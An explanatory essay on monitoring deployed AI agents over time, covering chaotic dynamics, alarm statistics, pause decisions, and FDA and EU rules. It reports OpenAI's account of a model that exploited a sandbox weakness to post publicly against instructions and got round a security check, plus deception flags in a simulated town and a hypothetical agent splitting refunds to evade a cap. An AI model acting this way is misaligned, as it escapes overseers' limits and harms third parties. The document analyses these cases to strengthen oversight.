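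Mathematicians call this sensitive dependence on initial conditions, and it's a defining feature of chaos. It limits weather forecasts even though scientists understand the equations well. Pacchiardi and colleagues think it plausible in AI agents, because models combine text and manage memory in ways complicated enough to amplify small differences. They present no measurements. They also think developers might be able to design agents in which differences shrink instead.

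Two runs that start almost identically and end far apart are enough to show that a system can be sensitive to its starting conditions, but a thousand pairs that stay close can't rule this out. The next pair might start from a more sensitive state, and a deployed agent may reach states that no sandbox run visited.

Even the positive proof needs care with language models, because two exact copies can behave differently by chance. To show that the small difference mattered, researchers have to give both copies the same random draws, or run many copies from each starting point and compare the range of outcomes.

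### More than one place to end up

The other obstacle is that a test may reach only one of a system's attractors, or stable end states. An agent's memory can create several attractors because it reinforces whatever it already contains.

Suppose the shop's agent looks up three past complaints at random and does what it did in most of them. If x is the share of past complaints that ended in a refund, the chance that the next one will is

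3x² − 2x³

Suppose also that each large batch of new cases replaces the old ones in memory. An agent that starts with 45% refunds will grant refunds in 42.5% of the next batch, then 38.9%, then 33.6%, and less than 1% by the eighth. An agent that follows the same rule but starts above 50%, at 55%, will grant refunds in more than 99% by then.

If the team always starts its tests with a memory containing 20% refunds, every run will end with almost none. It could repeat the test a thousand times without learning that the other end state exists. To find it, the team has to start runs from different memories, including some bad ones.

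This invented agent isn't chaotic. Starting at 20% or 21% leads to the same end state, and small differences in the starting point matter only near 50%. A system can be chaotic, have more than one possible end state, or both. Chance can also push a real agent from one end state to another, and customers who give high ratings for refunds can make the generous state harder to leave.

Every published *Emergence World* run began with empty memories, neutral relationships and three credits per agent. More runs from the same start can't show what the Claude agents would do in a town with a history of theft. Simulating a rogue agent or a sudden shortage, which the platform supports, would be a good way to look for other end states.

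Akkil and colleagues gave each of the five worlds a different label, which doesn't support their claim that the worlds "cluster" around a small number of attractors. The unpublished repeat runs would be better evidence.

### Was the first week enough?

Akkil and colleagues report that the crime curves separated within the first week and that the worlds' outcomes were "essentially fixed by then". They conclude that early warning looks achievable. But two of the five worlds had no later course to predict, because the Grok and GPT-5-mini agents were dead by the end of that week.

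In the other three worlds, important changes came later. All 29 of the judge's deception flags in the Claude world came after the first nine dates. In the mixed world, crime levelled off and the population collapsed in the second week. Extending the judge's average daily count for the first seven dates to all 17 predicts 605 violations for the Gemini world and 308 for the mixed one, based on raw counts that include false alarms. This forecast puts the two worlds in the right order, but the actual counts were much higher, at 1,018 and 600.

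With only five worlds and eleven indicators, it's also easy to find an apparent warning sign by chance. An indicator that has nothing to do with survival and ranks the worlds at random still has a 20% chance of putting the two worlds where everyone died in its top two or bottom two places. If all eleven indicators were like this and independent of each other, the chance that at least one would separate those two worlds perfectly from the rest would be 91%.

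A more basic problem is that the researchers knew which model ran each world. If every Grok world collapses, as their remark about repeat runs suggests, they could predict the outcome from the model's name before the first day. Observing the first week is useful only if it allows a better prediction than the name alone.

A proper test would use worlds that were not used to build the forecast. The team would fix its forecasting rule in advance, run new worlds with other models and starting conditions, and record each world's probability of collapse at a set point, for example on day three. The Brier score measures the forecast's error as the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a collapse and 0 otherwise. Suppose four of ten new worlds collapse. A rule that gave those four a 90% chance of collapse and the other six a 20% chance would score 0.028, while a rule that gave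 every world a 40% chance would score 0.24. But if a rule that used only the model's name scored 0.03, three days of observation would have barely improved the forecast.

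## When should a detected change lead to retesting or a halt?

When the shop's detector raises an alarm in week five, the agent is still answering complaints, and the team has to decide what to do with it. The options, from mildest to most severe, are:

- Keep watching: leave the agent alone until the next battery.
- Investigate: read the transcripts that led up to the alarm, and check whether the model, the probes or the judge changed.
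- Retest: run the battery again on new forks, with extra probes for the suspected behaviour.
- Restore: replace the agent's memory with a copy saved before the change.
- Restrict: let the agent keep working with less power, for instance by requiring a manager's approval for every refund.
- Stop: take the agent offline and have staff answer the complaints.

Restoring an earlier state helps only if the cause lies in what the agent has stored. The team should save the current state first so that it doesn't lose the evidence. If customers still reward refunds with high ratings, the restored agent may develop the same problem again.

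Pacchiardi and colleagues propose circuit-breakers, which pause or undo learning when a monitor detects that a system's behaviour is becoming unpredictable. The shop could similarly block writes to the agent's memory, so the agent keeps working but learns nothing more while the team investigates.

### How many alarms are real?

Suppose a real shift occurs in 5% of weeks, the detector catches 80% of these shifts, and it raises a false alarm in 5% of the other weeks. Twenty agents working for 50 weeks give 1,000 agent-weeks. Fifty of them contain a real shift, and the detector catches 40. It also raises 47.5 false alarms in the other 950. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

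40 / (40 + 47.5) ≈ 46%

Over half the alarms are false, even though the detector is right in 95% of the weeks without a shift, because such weeks are much more common than weeks with one. The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how often shifts occur (the base rate). If shifts occurred in 1% of weeks, 14% of alarms would be real. If they occurred in 20% of the weeks that follow a model update, 80% of the alarms in those weeks would be real. The same alarm can therefore justify a stronger response just after an update than in an ordinary week.

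A retest helps a great deal. If it has the same error rates as the first test and its errors are independent, 93% of the alarms it confirms will be real. But it will miss a fifth of the real shifts that the first test caught, so the two tests together catch only 64% of real shifts. The errors may also not be independent. If a changed judge model caused the first false alarm, it will probably cause a second.

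### What a mistake costs

Let p be the probability that the shift is real, H the harm that a pause would then prevent, and C the cost of the pause, which the shop pays whether or not the shift is real. Pausing is worthwhile on average if

p × H > C, or p > C/H

If a pause costs $200 and would prevent $2,000 in bad refunds, the team should pause at any probability above 10%, so one alarm is enough. If it would prevent only $300, the probability has to exceed 67%, and the team should retest first.

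The same costs determine how sensitive the detector should be. Suppose a stricter setting catches only 60% of shifts but cuts false alarms to 1% of the other weeks. If the team pauses after every alarm, and a shift does harm only when the detector misses it, the total cost over 1,000 agent-weeks is:

| Setting | Pauses | Missed shifts | Cost if a missed shift costs $2,000 | Cost if it costs $600 |
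|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 87.5 | 10 | $37,500 | $23,500 |
| Strict | 39.5 | 20 | $47,900 | $19,900 |

The sensitive setting is cheaper whenever a missed shift costs more than $960, or 4.8 times as much as a pause.

H is usually a guess. An agent that can delete records or move large sums might do almost no harm in most shifts and ruin the business in one. For such an agent, a restriction with little downside makes sense even when the alarm is probably false. A pause can also do harm if people depend on the agent for something urgent.

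### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a halt that followed observed incidents rather than a statistical alarm. The company had built a general-purpose model to work on its own for very long periods and had given some staff limited, monitored access. While they used it, the model did things that existing tests hadn't revealed.

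Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment in which they worked, but the new model often kept trying. In one case, it was competing on a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly. It had been told to post results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then submitted publicly on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and several later record entries cite it, so stopping the model couldn't undo the disclosure.

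In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check blocked it, the model found a way round. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when the outcome isn't, so a monitor that approves or blocks single actions may miss the problem.

OpenAI paused internal access, wrote new tests based on the incidents and changed the model's training. It had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and training the model to remember them helped it stay within its limits for longer. This fits the compaction study, in which agents broke rules that had been left out of their summaries. OpenAI also added a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it. The user then decides whether to continue.

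Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI describes the ones they missed as low in severity. One of the missed actions was a command that would have tried to stop every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out. The low rating may be fair, but luck seems to have limited the damage.

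OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed. It doesn't say how many sessions there were, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on the rate of such failures. The replay is also better evidence about known failures than about new ones. OpenAI is expanding access in stages because it accepts that no fixed set of tests can cover everything. The first safeguards were deliberately cautious, and the company has since adjusted them to interrupt users less often, which involves the same trade-off between missed shifts and false alarms that the shop faces.

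### How regulators treat medical software that changes

Since at least 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been working on software that changes after approval. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

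FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan contain three parts: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol sets the pass marks in advance. The guidance applies both to changes that people make and to software that keeps learning automatically. The current edition (2025) asks for the same three parts. It also explains when a change still needs a new application, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

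If an update fails its preset test, the manufacturer can't simply lower the pass mark. Under the 2024 text, a significant change that departs from the plan will probably need a new application, and the FDA can go to court or have devices seized if a manufacturer goes ahead without one. A manufacturer that claims its device is equivalent to another company's device with a plan must compare it with the version the FDA authorised before any of the planned changes. Otherwise, a series of small changes could move the standard a long way.

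After authorisation, manufacturers of devices that need full premarket approval must still list even the smaller changes in periodic reports. Vokinger and colleagues (cited by Pacchiardi and colleagues) argue for monitoring devices after approval and for standardised tests while a device learns.

The shop could write a similar plan, allowing the agent to store customers' preferences but not new refund rules, and putting an updated memory into use only if the agent breaks the policy on no more than 4% of probes. This would work for changes that somebody foresaw, but nobody planned the unrequested refunds. Medical software also has a stated purpose to test against, but a general-purpose system may learn separately from each user across a huge range of tasks, so Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to test one after every adaptation.

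### What EU law requires after release

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The Act treats the models inside these systems separately. According to the European Commission's *Article 72*, which shows the text as of 27 July 2026, providers must actively collect and analyse data on how their systems perform. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers and Post-Market Monitoring Plan* adds that this monitoring must last throughout a system's lifetime and be proportionate to its risks. The legal purpose of the monitoring, as defined in Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX*, is to find any need for immediate corrective or preventive action.

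This monitoring checks compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, most of which don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had moved the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The duties for the most advanced general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. Systemic risk is roughly the risk of large-scale harm from these models' most advanced capabilities. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* explains that providers must assess and reduce these risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. They can use a code of practice to show that they comply. The code is voluntary and came out on 10 July 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI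 Act*.

Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the code's section on these risks. Its drafters assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. Signatories commit to monitoring their models after release and updating their risk report if the case for a model's safety has been seriously weakened. Reasons for an update include a material change in the model's capabilities or propensities, access to new tools, and serious incidents or near misses. If a provider deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

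Providers also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed. If the risks are no longer acceptable, they have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. The deadline for a first incident report ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property.

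One provision resembles the FDA's preset pass marks. Before release, a provider must list the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for considering the model safe would no longer hold. This makes it harder to explain a problem away later.

But the code is about models, so if the shop's agent goes wrong because of its notes, the model's provider may see nothing unusual. Providers do have to monitor their models in systems they run themselves, but the shop runs its own agent.

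### Objections to long-term monitoring

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, support monitoring but describe several obstacles to it. For example, a bank that used agents to sign up customers would find it too expensive to keep and process every reasoning step and tool call. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend recording less detail, much as network engineers log one data packet in a thousand, and monitoring high-stakes agents more heavily.

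Sampling has to suit the behaviour, though. If the shop kept each action with a probability of one in a thousand, it would have a one-in-a-million chance of keeping both halves of a split refund. It would do better to sample whole episodes and keep the records of every refund. Also, a reader who discovers a new behaviour in week nine can't look for it in week two's transcripts if they have been deleted.

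Checking the records also costs money. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the extra computing cost of one safety check from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a thorough one only on suspicious cases. A light check may miss a harmful sequence in which every step looks harmless, so some unflagged sessions need a thorough check too.

Too many alerts can overwhelm the people who review them. With the error rates above, monitoring 1,000 agents would produce about 88 alarms a week. At two hours each, review would take 175 hours, more than four people's full-time work. Srikumar and Nguyen point to computer security, where 71% of the staff who handle alerts report burnout. Giving priority to agents that can do the most damage reduces the load, but reviewers still need to know the subject, because someone who doesn't know the refund policy can't tell whether a generous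 refund violates it.

Long-term records also put users' privacy at risk, because complaints contain names, addresses and sometimes medical details. Srikumar and Nguyen want companies to decide from the start what they record, who can read it and how long they keep it. The shop could replace each customer's name with a fixed ID, so that readers can still see when two payments go to the same customer. Determined readers might still identify people from other details, so the shop would also need to limit access and set deletion dates. The EU code lists privacy-preserving logging among its suggested methods. Under the code, providers should also keep documentation on serious incidents for at least five years, but this doesn't require keeping every conversation.

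The evidence is often split between companies as well. The model's provider may have the reasoning, the shop may have the memory files, and a payments firm may have the refund records. Srikumar and Nguyen propose a common format for agents' records, which would make them easier to combine, but the companies would still have to agree to share them.

Some critics would rather limit what agents can do than monitor them. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that limits cover only the failures somebody predicted. The escape of OpenAI's model from its sandbox supports their argument. Still, a payments system that caps the total refund on each order would prevent the split refund without anyone having to detect it.

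### Law, policy and proposals

These measures differ in how far they bind anyone:

| Status | Measures |
|---|---|
| Law in force | US authorisation rules for changes to medical devices; EU duties to assess risks and report incidents for the most advanced models |
| Law with postponed duties | EU requirements for high-risk systems |
| Official but not binding | The FDA's advice on what a plan should contain; the EU code of practice |
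| Company policy | OpenAI's pause, new tests and staged return |
| Proposals | Circuit-breakers for learning; monitoring according to risk; a common record format |

A shop's refund agent probably isn't a medical device or a high-risk system, so the team has to make its own rule. It should do so before the first alarm, because evidence against an agent with excellent ratings is tempting to dismiss. The rule might be that after any alarm, the team requires approval for all refunds and retests the agent within a day. If the retest confirms the problem, the team would restore the agent's last good memory. If the agent splits a payment to avoid the limit, the team would stop it at once.
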